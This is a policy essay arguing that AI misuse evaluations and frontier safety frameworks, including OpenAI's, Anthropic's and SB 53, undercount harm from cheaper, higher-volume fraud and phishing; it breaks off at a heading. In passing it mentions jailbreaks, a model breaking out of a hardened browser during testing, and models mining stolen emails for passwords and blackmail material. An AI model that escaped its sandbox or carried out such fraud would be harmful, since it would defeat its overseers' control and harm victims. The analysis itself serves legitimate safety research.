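# Why misuse evaluations focused on novel capabilities may miss harms from volume and access

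## What misuse evaluations measure, and how harm can grow without a new capability

A misuse evaluation tests how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help a person cause harm on purpose. Developers also call it a dangerous-capability evaluation, and they usually run it before they release a model. These models are general-purpose systems, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, so the skill in chemistry or programming that helps a student can also help a poisoner or a thief. Evaluators concentrate on a few dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, compared twelve companies' published policies and found that the companies most often worry about help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself.

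An alarming answer from a model proves little on its own, because a search engine may return the same answer. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, recall a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to build them. The exercise drew policymakers' attention, but nobody had checked whether the students could have done as well with Google. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm compared with a stated baseline of what the same person could do without it. A related term, marginal risk, means the risk that one model adds to what other models and tools already make available.

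### Three ways to test a model

Evaluators have three usual methods, which Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes along with their weaknesses.

The cheapest kind of evaluation is the automated test, in which a model answers multiple-choice questions, responds to open prompts or works through a multi-step task, and software scores the result. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on reading the biological literature, interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences, and VCT has 322 laboratory scenarios written by virologists with doctorates. Anyone can rerun such a test on the next model and compare scores. But no human user takes part, so the test doesn't capture how a person misusing a model would rephrase a request after a failed attempt.

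In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. A biologist may test whether the model can plan an experiment or tell a good idea from a bad one, and a security researcher may try to write prompts that get past its refusals. The results depend heavily on who does the testing and what resources they have. Goldstein and Sastry point out that a failure to get anything dangerous is also hard to interpret, because a better prompt or an extra software tool might have succeeded.

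The human uplift trial borrows its design from medicine. Researchers give one group access to a model, withhold it from a comparable group, and set both the same task. Zhang cites a trial from March 2026 in which novices with several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with ordinary internet search. The choice of task matters a great deal here. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, sets two other results side by side. Non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Yet in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, who had to carry out the physical steps, researchers found no significant effect of AI on finishing the multi-stage work. (That trial used models from mid-2025, so it says little about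 what current ones would do.)

In all three methods, the evaluator arranges the attempt. Software submits the questions, red-teamers are contracted to attack the model, and volunteers try because the researchers asked them to. The results therefore measure what happens when someone tries, but not how many people will try or how often.

### What a capability threshold triggers

Test results matter more because companies have tied decisions to them. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or stop. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. When a model crosses one, the company may have to guard its weights (the file of learned numbers that a thief could copy and run), add protections such as misuse filters or limits on who can use the model, or halt release or even development until the protections are ready.

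Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In 2026, OpenAI's Astra became the first model to reach the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had tested it with automated benchmarks and expert assessments. In one of the expert assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its protections, and limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

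OpenAI then released the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. A model that crosses a threshold can therefore still reach the public, but some are held back. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release over cybersecurity concerns, as Zhang notes. The rules are also changing. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

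### Four things that "new" can mean

People who discuss these thresholds often speak of "new" or "novel" capabilities, and the word covers at least four different changes.

A model might enable a kind of harm that nobody could inflict before. It might help an offender commit an existing crime that they previously lacked the skill to commit. It might let an offender who could already commit a crime do so a thousand times as often. Or it might reduce the money or time the crime takes. Offenders tend to commit more crimes when each takes less money or time, but not always. A gang whose expenses fall by half may commit the same number of crimes and keep the savings.

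*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) distinguished new threats from the expansion of existing ones. Its examples of new threats included a swarm of drones that each fly their own path, which no human team could steer. Its main example of expansion was spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This takes skilled labour, but if software does the research and writing, the fraudster may no longer even need to speak the victim's language.

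Brundage and colleagues also explained why expansion should happen. They call an AI system "efficient" if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and "scalable" if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. As efficient systems spread, more people can carry out attacks, while scalable systems let existing attackers strike more often. Systems with both properties make it worthwhile to attack victims who were previously not worth the trouble. They add that people may also be more willing to attack when they feel anonymous and never have to face the victim.

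On paper, later definitions cover much of the harm from volume and access. OpenAI's test for a "net new" risk is whether the outcome was out of reach before frontier AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". CSIS likewise calls a capability significantly dangerous when it lets more people achieve a harmful outcome, or substantially raises the speed or scale at which they can do so. If evaluations still miss such harms, the reason would have to be what evaluators measure and how severe a harm must be before it counts, rather than a failure to think of the possibility.

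### Volume, access and the arithmetic of harm

Volume and access are easy to confuse. Volume is the number of harmful attempts that all offenders make in a given period. Access is the number of people who can use a harmful ability, given its price, the skill it requires and the restrictions on it.

Volume and access can change independently. If an established gang automates its letter-writing, volume rises but access does not change. If a developer publishes a model that anyone could use for fraud but nobody does, access widens while volume stays the same. Access depends partly on the release condition, meaning the terms on which people can use a model. Two models with identical test scores can therefore differ enormously in access. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts. Zhang stresses that once the company lets people download the weights,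 it can neither monitor those users nor take the model back.

The link between access and volume is the low-skill entrant, a person who starts committing a crime because a tool now supplies the skill it used to require. A simple formula shows what such people do to the total:

E = N × P × h

Here E is expected annual harm, N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success.

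In an invented example, scammers make 1,000,000 attempts a year, 0.5% succeed, and each victim loses $2,000, for a total of 5,000 victims and $10 million in losses. Then a cheap tool becomes available and attempts triple. Many of the new scammers are clumsy, so the overall success rate drops to 0.3%, but there are now 9,000 victims and $18 million in losses. The table shows one way to arrive at those totals.

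| | Attempts | Success rate | Victims | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 | $10 million |
| After: established scammers | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 | $10 million |
| After: newcomers | 2,000,000 | 0.2% | 4,000 | $8 million |
| After: everyone | 3,000,000 | 0.3% | 9,000 | $18 million |

A test of success per attempt would show a 40% decline in a year when losses rose by 80%. The average success rate fell because the mix of scammers changed, not because any scammer in the table became less successful.

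An uplift trial would be more informative because it compares newcomers who have the tool with similar newcomers who don't. If newcomers almost never succeeded without the tool and succeeded 0.2% of the time with it, the researchers would detect a gain. But they would also see that a novice with the tool is still far less capable than a practised scammer, and they might reasonably rate the model as a minor concern. That rating would be accurate for each newcomer but wouldn't account for the two million attempts.

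Goldstein and Sastry use a similar breakdown. They separate whether a model can serve a malicious use at all, how well it serves, and whether people actually use it that way. Under the last heading they treat frequency as a separate factor, because one terrorist who asks a model about chemical weapons once poses a different risk from dozens of groups who ask routinely. Evaluators can study the first two questions before release, but they can observe frequency only afterwards, and then only in part, because offenders hide. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a partial way around this. They link a model's cost-effectiveness to how accessible a misuse becomes and how far it could scale, and evaluators can measure cost before release.

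The formula's three factors affect one another. A flood of scams may make people warier, which lowers P, and newcomers may go after smaller sums, which lowers h. In the example, if the overall success rate had dropped below about 0.17%, tripled attempts would have produced less harm than before. But a fall in P does not necessarily make scams unprofitable. Brundage and colleagues observed that generic phishing makes money despite very low success rates purely because senders do so much of it.

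Volume also matters more for some dangers than for others. With a biological weapon, N is tiny and h could be enormous, so the risk depends almost entirely on whether anyone can do it at all, and a test of ability is the right place to start. Fraud involves a great many attempts with a modest loss each time, so a method designed for one of these dangers may work poorly for the other.

### The claim, and what would count against it

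The claim examined here is that misuse evaluations systematically undercount the harm from more attempts and more people making them, because they mostly measure what a model adds to one person's ability. Every test has errors, but for the undercount to be systematic, the errors in these evaluations would have to consistently make the estimate of harm too low.

The claim would be false, or much weaker than it sounds, if companies already took volume into account. Some evidence suggests they do. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity refers to the volume of existing attacks, and Zhang's survey of company policies found many that name novices or low-skilled actors as well as experts. But a threshold that mentions volume still needs a test that measures it, and it is not clear that any of the three usual methods provides one.

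The claim would also fail if cheaper tools did not produce more crime. Each crime has a bottleneck, a step that limits how often offenders can carry it out. If the bottleneck in fraud is moving the stolen money, and AI does not help with that step, then even perfect AI-written scam messages may barely change the number of completed frauds. Attempts might also rise sharply while better defences cut the success rate enough to keep total harm flat.

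Capability may still be a good enough proxy for volume. The models that would increase ordinary crime may be the same ones that cross a threshold for some graver danger, and the safeguards that follow may limit ordinary crime too. In that case, leaving volume out of the tests would do little harm. This seems doubtful for fraud, since writing a persuasive message takes far less ability than breaking into a hardened browser, but the question has to be settled with evidence rather than arithmetic.

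A company may deal with harms that these tests miss in other parts of its work. OpenAI reserves its framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that its wider safety measures deal with many lesser ones. A company could reasonably leave fraud to the staff who watch for abuse after release. The claim matters in practice only if the company also leaves the harm out of everything else it considers when deciding whether to release a model and on what terms.

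## What company frameworks and laws count as serious misuse

Under the published rules, misuse evaluations cover more than whether a model helps experts do something new. Several of the rules cover help for people with little training who want to make known weapons, and OpenAI's description of the biological danger includes how often attacks would happen as well as how bad they would be. Most ordinary crime still falls outside these rules because the harm is too small or too gradual, or because it belongs to a subject that the company doesn't test.

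Companies often revise these texts, so the date of each one matters. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its policy dated between February and May 2026, and a fifth followed in July.

### The five criteria in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which dangers need capability thresholds, regular testing and safeguards prepared in advance. A risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". To see how each criterion works, suppose a model let people with no experience run long, personalized scams on thousands of victims at once.

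A model that causes a huge increase in an old crime could meet the "net new" test, which takes scale and cost into account. Evaluators compare the model with the tools available at a fixed date, such as 2021, without frontier AI. This shows the combined effect of a series of small increases, which might never look important if evaluators compared each model only with the one before it.

Fraud also meets the plausibility criterion fairly easily. OpenAI must be able to trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm, and in fraud that path is short, since the model persuades the victim to pay.

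OpenAI's severity criterion is much harder to meet. A harm counts as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Each victim in the previous section's invented example lost $2,000, so it would take 100 million victims to reach $200 billion. OpenAI doesn't state a period, so in principle one could add up losses caused by many offenders over many years.

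The "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion removes most of that possibility. It requires that severe harm be felt immediately or be inevitable because there is no feasible remedy. Fraud losses build up one victim at a time, so banks, police and the developer can respond while the total is still rising. OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose this criterion, but a reasonable argument for it is that a company can watch a slow harm develop and then act, which it can't do once a pathogen is spreading. That argument depends on somebody watching the total and on the response working.

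OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable probably excludes more harms than it appears to. To meet it, OpenAI must be able to build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. A test can show whether a model can run a convincing scam, but not how many people will use it that way. Capability tests therefore track a harm less closely the more it depends on volume, which weakens the case for setting a threshold for it.

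OpenAI also chose three subjects to track: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped a fourth, persuasion, in April 2025, explaining that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks don't meet its criteria. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The examples it gives are political. A model that can persuade someone to change their vote might also persuade them to hand over their savings. OpenAI's explanation doesn't discuss fraud, although its general investigations of misuse could still catch it.

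OpenAI says it sets a high severity bar so that the worst risks receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". This is a serious argument. Crossing a threshold can delay a release or stop development, and if every model that could write a good scam letter crossed one, the thresholds would soon mean very little. Staff would also have less time for the rare dangers that could kill thousands. The argument justifies keeping fraud out of this framework, but it doesn't show that fraud needs no threshold anywhere. The framework sets none for the lesser harms that OpenAI leaves to its other safety work.

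### Novices and known attacks at the High level

Within the subjects it tracks, OpenAI is concerned with much more than capabilities that would be new to experts. It describes two levels: High, at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, at which a model could open unprecedented ones.

For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats, compared with unlimited use of 2021 tools. A novice here is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. A model reaches Critical if it enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a regulated or new agent without human involvement when connected to laboratory equipment.

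OpenAI's cybersecurity levels follow a similar pattern. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful security flaws. OpenAI says the danger is a higher volume of existing kinds of attack, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. A model reaches Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or if it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

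This framework requires safeguards before a model at the High level is released. A developer following it would therefore have to add safeguards to a model that helped beginners make a known type of weapon, even if experts learned nothing from it.

The harder problem is that OpenAI's tests don't directly measure part of the risk it describes. Its table of thresholds describes the danger at the High biological level as a greater "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with known kinds of agent. In the previous section's formula, frequency belongs to N, the number of attempts. But the threshold itself concerns what a novice could do with the model's help. OpenAI's evaluations test the model's knowledge of five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release, and whether it can use tools, for instance to order ingredients online. These results bear on P, the chance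 that an attempt succeeds, but don't directly measure how many people would make the attempt.

That may be good enough for biological weapons, because a large increase in the number of capable people is alarming even if no one can predict what they will do. It works less well for cyberattacks, where thousands of criminals are already active and the main question is how large the increase would be.

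OpenAI's safeguards also deal directly with volume and access. OpenAI can show that a release is safe by showing that monitors can catch malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm", or by giving access only to people unlikely to misuse the model. Under this framework, however, it applies these safeguards once a model has crossed, or seems likely to cross, a capability threshold in a tracked subject. A model that was dangerous only because it was useful to scammers would never trigger them.

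### A lower bar, but for one incident

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California law and the European Union's code for AI developers. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy for the most serious risks.

The new document has a far lower bar for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in property damage or losses. But the harm must arise from a single incident, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't require. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would cause $2 billion in losses and still not meet the test, because no single fraud would reach $1 billion.

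The document does address access. OpenAI includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" in its descriptions of both cyber risk and the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The cyber description also mentions the scaling of attacks. The document allows evidence from monitoring after release, market analyses and incident investigations as well as from model tests. A reviewer could therefore include the number of people misusing a model in the evidence.

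A model that gives material technical help to active operations using known methods stays in the lowest cyber tier, whose examples include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations". It moves to the middle tier if it gives small organisations a substantial gain by removing a bottleneck to scaling. Routine help for a very large number of ordinary attackers could therefore leave a model in the lowest tier, unless evaluators concluded that the help had removed such a bottleneck.

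Harmful manipulation is the category closest to fraud, but OpenAI defines it around influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The company calls its approach exploratory and has set no detailed tiers. It argues that measures such as monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing a model beforehand. That seems largely right for fraud, because a salesman and a swindler use the same persuasive ability and can only be told apart by how they use it. Under this approach, the decision to release a model doesn't depend on any measured level of persuasive ability.

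OpenAI's document covers theft under "loss of control", a category that includes conduct by an autonomous model that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The tiers for that category measure how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive its overseers, not how much money it could take from the public.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has four thresholds, none of which covers cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research. A model crosses the first weapons threshold by significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic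 damage, whether or not those weapons are new. The second weapons threshold covers new weapons, and to cross it a model would have to replace some of the world's few leading specialists.

Anthropic covers cyber risk in a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's law. It describes the framework as a tiered system that covers offensive cyber capabilities, CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Neither the framework nor Anthropic's scaling policy lists fraud as a risk. The scaling policy concerns only the most extreme outcomes, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

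Anthropic has nevertheless considered how many people could use a model, as well as what the model could do. In May 2025 it decided that one of its security standards need not protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. One reason was that the weapons danger it had in mind involved large numbers of users reaching a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards, was more likely to cause that than theft of the weights.

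Companies can also hold back a model over a risk even if they have set no formal threshold for it. Anthropic held back Mythos, for example, though its scaling policy has no cyber threshold. In such cases, outsiders have no stated standard for judging the decision.

Version 3.0 (2025) of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, one of the twelve policies that METR compared, sets "critical capability levels" for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, among other subjects. The weapons level refers to actors with low to medium resources, so it too goes beyond experts. These misuse levels are defined by whether a model would add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on the number of attempts as well as the damage from each, so this wording could account for volume better than a test of ability alone. The severity requirement would still exclude most individual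 frauds, and the framework has no specific threshold for fraud.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, is the clearest exception. The catastrophic outcomes Meta wanted to prevent included widespread economic damage to people or companies from long-form fraud and scams carried out at scale. The framework also covered the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill.

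OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its own five criteria. Meta also required outcomes to be net new and either instantaneous or irremediable, yet it included mass fraud. The two companies reached different answers from similar criteria, which suggests that the results depended largely on their choice of subjects. Meta's wording dates from early 2025 and isn't evidence of how the company makes decisions today, but it does show that a framework for catastrophic risk can include fraud.

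### California: how the definition works

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law's definition of that term largely determines which risks the framework must cover. AGORA, a public database of AI legislation, has the full text (*California SB 53*, 2025).

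A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following: give expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a listed crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or escape the control of its developer or user. The listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense, a common kind of fraud.

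Under SB 53, both the size of the harm and the type of conduct must qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents them as alternatives, which would make the law far broader than it is.

"Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help, not the person who receives it. The law therefore covers low-skill entrants in the case of weapons. For example, giving a beginner expert-level instructions for a known nerve agent meets the definition if the possible harm is large enough.

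Fraud is different, as three hypothetical operations show. In the first, a gang uses a model to write messages, but its members read the replies and choose whom to pursue. Because people are supervising the model, the operation falls outside the definition even if it steals $5 billion. In the second, a single automated system finds victims, talks to them and collects the money on its own. That conduct is on the list, but the loss must still exceed $1 billion in one incident, which at $2,000 a victim would mean more than 500,000 victims. The law doesn't define "single incident", so a lawyer could argue that an entire automated campaign qualifies. In the third, ten thousand newcomers each run a small automated scam of their own. Their scams would be very hard to describe as a single incident, whatever the total loss.

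The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Legislators added this exemption to meet objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed. The exemption depends on what people can find elsewhere, not on how much time or money it takes to find and use it, whereas OpenAI's "net new" test includes cost. But because the exemption covers information and not labour, it would probably not excuse a model that wrote ten thousand scam letters tailored to ten thousand people, even though a guide to writing such letters is public. That case would already be excluded by the other parts of the definition.

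These limits affect what the state will learn. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law defines these as harm from a catastrophic risk and certain cases of stolen weights, lost control or deception by a model. A steady rise in AI-assisted fraud would produce no reports, so it would not appear in the yearly summaries that the state starts publishing in 2027. The annual review of the law's definitions may not help, because it concerns which models and companies the law covers, not which harms count as catastrophic.

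Companies can do more than the law requires. The law mainly requires disclosure and doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer must stop. But a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives it a reason to commit to little more than the legal minimum in that framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their voluntary policies separate from the frameworks the law requires.

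### New York and the European Union

New York has adopted the same definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repeats California's three kinds of conduct, single-incident condition and exemption for public information. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law, known as the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

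*New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the original and amended RAISE Act by the law firm Cooley, reports that the amendment added the single-incident wording. That removed one possible way to count cumulative harm, though perhaps not a very promising one, because the earlier text was limited to similar kinds of conduct and, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, required the harm to be a probable consequence of what the developer did. New York's reporting rules are somewhat stricter than California's, with a 72-hour deadline, but apply to the same narrow set of incidents. From 2028, the office in charge must also publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to any part of the law.

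The EU's AI Act leaves more room for harms from volume. It defines a systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by whether its negative effects can spread widely, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars for a single event. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch responsible AI organisation ALLAI, explains that signatories must list possible systemic risks before major decisions such as a release. They start from broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. A large increase in fraud could fit under more than one of these.

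The code then names four risks for particular attention: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* closely follows the code's descriptions of cyber and weapons risk, including the language on barriers to entry, so the European text also covers access for those two subjects. Fraud is not one of the four, so a developer would have to add it on its own initiative. The code's broad wording allows a company to consider cumulative fraud, but OpenAI's document, which serves as its public summary under the code, addresses only the four named risks.

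Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), evaluations remain integral throughout a model's life, and signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. Companies can't easily assess a safeguard against misuse without some idea of how much misuse gets through, so this duty could lead them to count it.

The table compares the texts on the points that matter most for volume and access. "Ordinary fraud" here means people using a model to deceive others for money, without hacking or letting the model act on its own.

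| Text | Known crimes or weapons | Low-skill actors | Cumulative harm | Ordinary fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Yes, at the High level | Yes, for biological and chemical weapons | Mostly no: harm must be immediate or beyond remedy | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes, for weapons and cyberattacks | Yes, through "barriers to entry" | No, under its numerical bar: one incident | No |
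| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Yes, for chemical and biological weapons | Yes, with basic technical training | Not addressed | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025 version) | Yes, for weapons and cyberattacks | Yes, for weapons | Possible, through "expected harm" | No |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025 version) | Yes | Yes, for weapons | Yes, for mass fraud | Only on a scale that causes widespread economic damage |
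| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes, for weapons | No: one incident | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Yes | Yes, for weapons | No: one incident | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, for weapons and cyberattacks | Possible, under its broad types of risk | Possible, but not a named risk |

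## The economics of crime: when cheaper tools lead to more harm

Leaving ordinary fraud out of the rules matters only if AI makes ordinary fraud more damaging. The argument that it does has four steps: a tool reduces the money, time or skill a crime takes; offenders make more attempts; more people become victims; and total harm rises. Long before chatbots existed, researchers were studying why one step may not lead to the next, mostly in spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

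### Why most people never face a tailored attack

For a criminal who is after money, an attack is worth making only if it earns more on average than it costs, or P × g > c, where P is the chance of success, g is the criminal's gain from a success and c is the cost of an attempt. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) that cost is the main limit on online crime. If attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack everyone all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is.

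Some attacks cost almost nothing per extra victim. A phisher who has the equipment can send ten million emails for little more than the cost of five million. Other attacks take work on every victim, such as studying a company before impersonating its director. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) explains that a criminal who spends hours on each person reaches far fewer people than a spammer, so those people have to be worth much more than average. Few people are worth that much because wealth is very concentrated, and most of the rest escape even if their passwords are terrible. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which will sometimes open a bank account. Learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

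Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fraudster pays a worker $20 to research each target on social media and contact them, and one target in a hundred falls for the fraud. Each success then costs $2,000, so nobody with less than that to steal is worth approaching. If a language model can do the same work equally well for 20 cents, the minimum falls to $20, and nearly everyone becomes worth targeting. An uplift trial that compared success rates with and without the model would show no difference, because the fraud still works on one target in a hundred.

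*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about hacking. It calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a security flaw and writing code to exploit it. This explains why hackers have concentrated on popular software. A program with 10 million users is harder to break into than one with 10,000, but not a thousand times harder. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, treats all victims alike because working out what each person would pay most to keep secret took too much labour. A model could search thousands of neglected programs for simple flaws, or read each victim's files for blackmail material.

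Carlini and colleagues tested the file-reading on half a million emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. A model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of the items it flagged were real passwords. A conventional scanning tool found about half as many, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were real. The model cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the older tool, but the extra passwords would repay the difference if each was worth more than 40 cents. A model also found, without human help, evidence that an executive was having an affair with another employee. Some of these attacks were still too expensive for wide use in 2025, though prices were falling fast.

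A criminal can also tolerate errors that would rule a model out for serious work. If 10% of attempts fail because the model imagined a flaw that wasn't there, the criminal loses about 10% of the takings. A model can therefore be profitable to misuse while its scores on a capability test still look mediocre. (Carlini and colleagues assumed that models could not match expert hackers. Astra has made that out of date, but the argument about cost doesn't depend on it.)

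### Whether offenders make more attempts

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, identify four reasons offenders adopt AI: it lowers costs, lets them attack many victims at once, is easy to use with little training, and gives them a better chance of getting past defences. On cost, they cite METR's 2024 finding that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour for tasks both could do.

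Lukošiūtė and Swanda then tested three leading models of the time on 100 requests that a hacker might make in the middle of a job, such as how to search a computer's memory for stored keys. Most were worded to sound innocent. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered between a third and just over half of them correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the danger as moderate, lower than those scores alone would suggest, because the help saved some time but didn't let a hacker attack many more victims, and complete beginners could do little with it. Taking adoption into account can therefore lower an estimate of risk as well as raise it, which counts against the claim that evaluations consistently underestimate risk. They did warn that automating a whole stage of a ransomware attack would be more worrying.

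AI-written phishing emails seem to meet all four conditions, and experiments have found them effective. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no surge in phishing after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre did not receive notably more reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop.

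### The phishing count and the closure of Freenom

APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023* (2023) shows that phishing attacks fell from a record 1.62 million in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.0 million in the third. APWG linked the drop to Freenom, a company that gave away web addresses in five country domains, including .tk. Meta first sued Freenom in December 2022 for failing to act on complaints about phishing sites, according to CircleID's *Meta Lawsuit Leads to Significant Decline in Phishing Domains Tied to Freenom* (2023). Freenom stopped registering new addresses the following month.

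Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited phishing. If phishers were short of free web addresses, a tool that wrote better emails would have made little difference.

The inference is reasonable, but Freenom's closure can't easily explain the whole drop. Freenom addresses had carried 14% of phishing attacks worldwide, according to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Landscape 2023*, while APWG's count fell by 38%. APWG attributes the decrease to the closure only "in part". Phishers also adapted quickly, and losing Freenom apparently slowed them down for only a few months. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Trends May July 2023* reports that attacks rose 21% in those three months even though the number of domain names fell by 15%, because phishers ran more attacks from each name.

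APWG's later figures show no lasting surge either.

| Period | Phishing attacks counted by APWG |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.8 million |
| 2022 | 4.7 million |
| 2023 | almost 5 million |
| 2024 | 3.76 million |
| 2025 | 3.8 million |
| January to June 2026 | 2.0 million |

Phishing grew fastest in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. But APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) records 425,808 attacks in June 2026, the highest monthly total since April 2023, though one month is too little to establish a trend.

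The Cybercrime Information Center's count of phishing attacks roughly doubled in about two years. Its *Phishing Trends* put the number at just over 500,000 in the three months to January 2024, and its *Phishing Activity* page gives 1.03 million for February to April 2026. APWG's count fell by about 10% between the nearest quarters. The two organisations gather reports from different sources, and changes in those sources could account for some of the gap.

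Neither count is a good measure of what AI makes cheaper. APWG counts phishing sites, and a phisher may advertise one site through thousands of different links. If AI let that phisher send ten times as many messages, the count would stay the same. The count also misses fraud that has moved to other channels. One APWG member, for example, recorded a 40% rise in phishing by text message between the first and second quarters of 2026. APWG's figures therefore make an enormous rise in phishing sites unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people fraudsters approached.

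Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that slow adoption may also explain the missing surge. That explanation was plausible in 2023 but became less so with each flat year, unless June 2026 turns out to be the start of the delayed rise.

### Why a scammer may prefer an unconvincing letter

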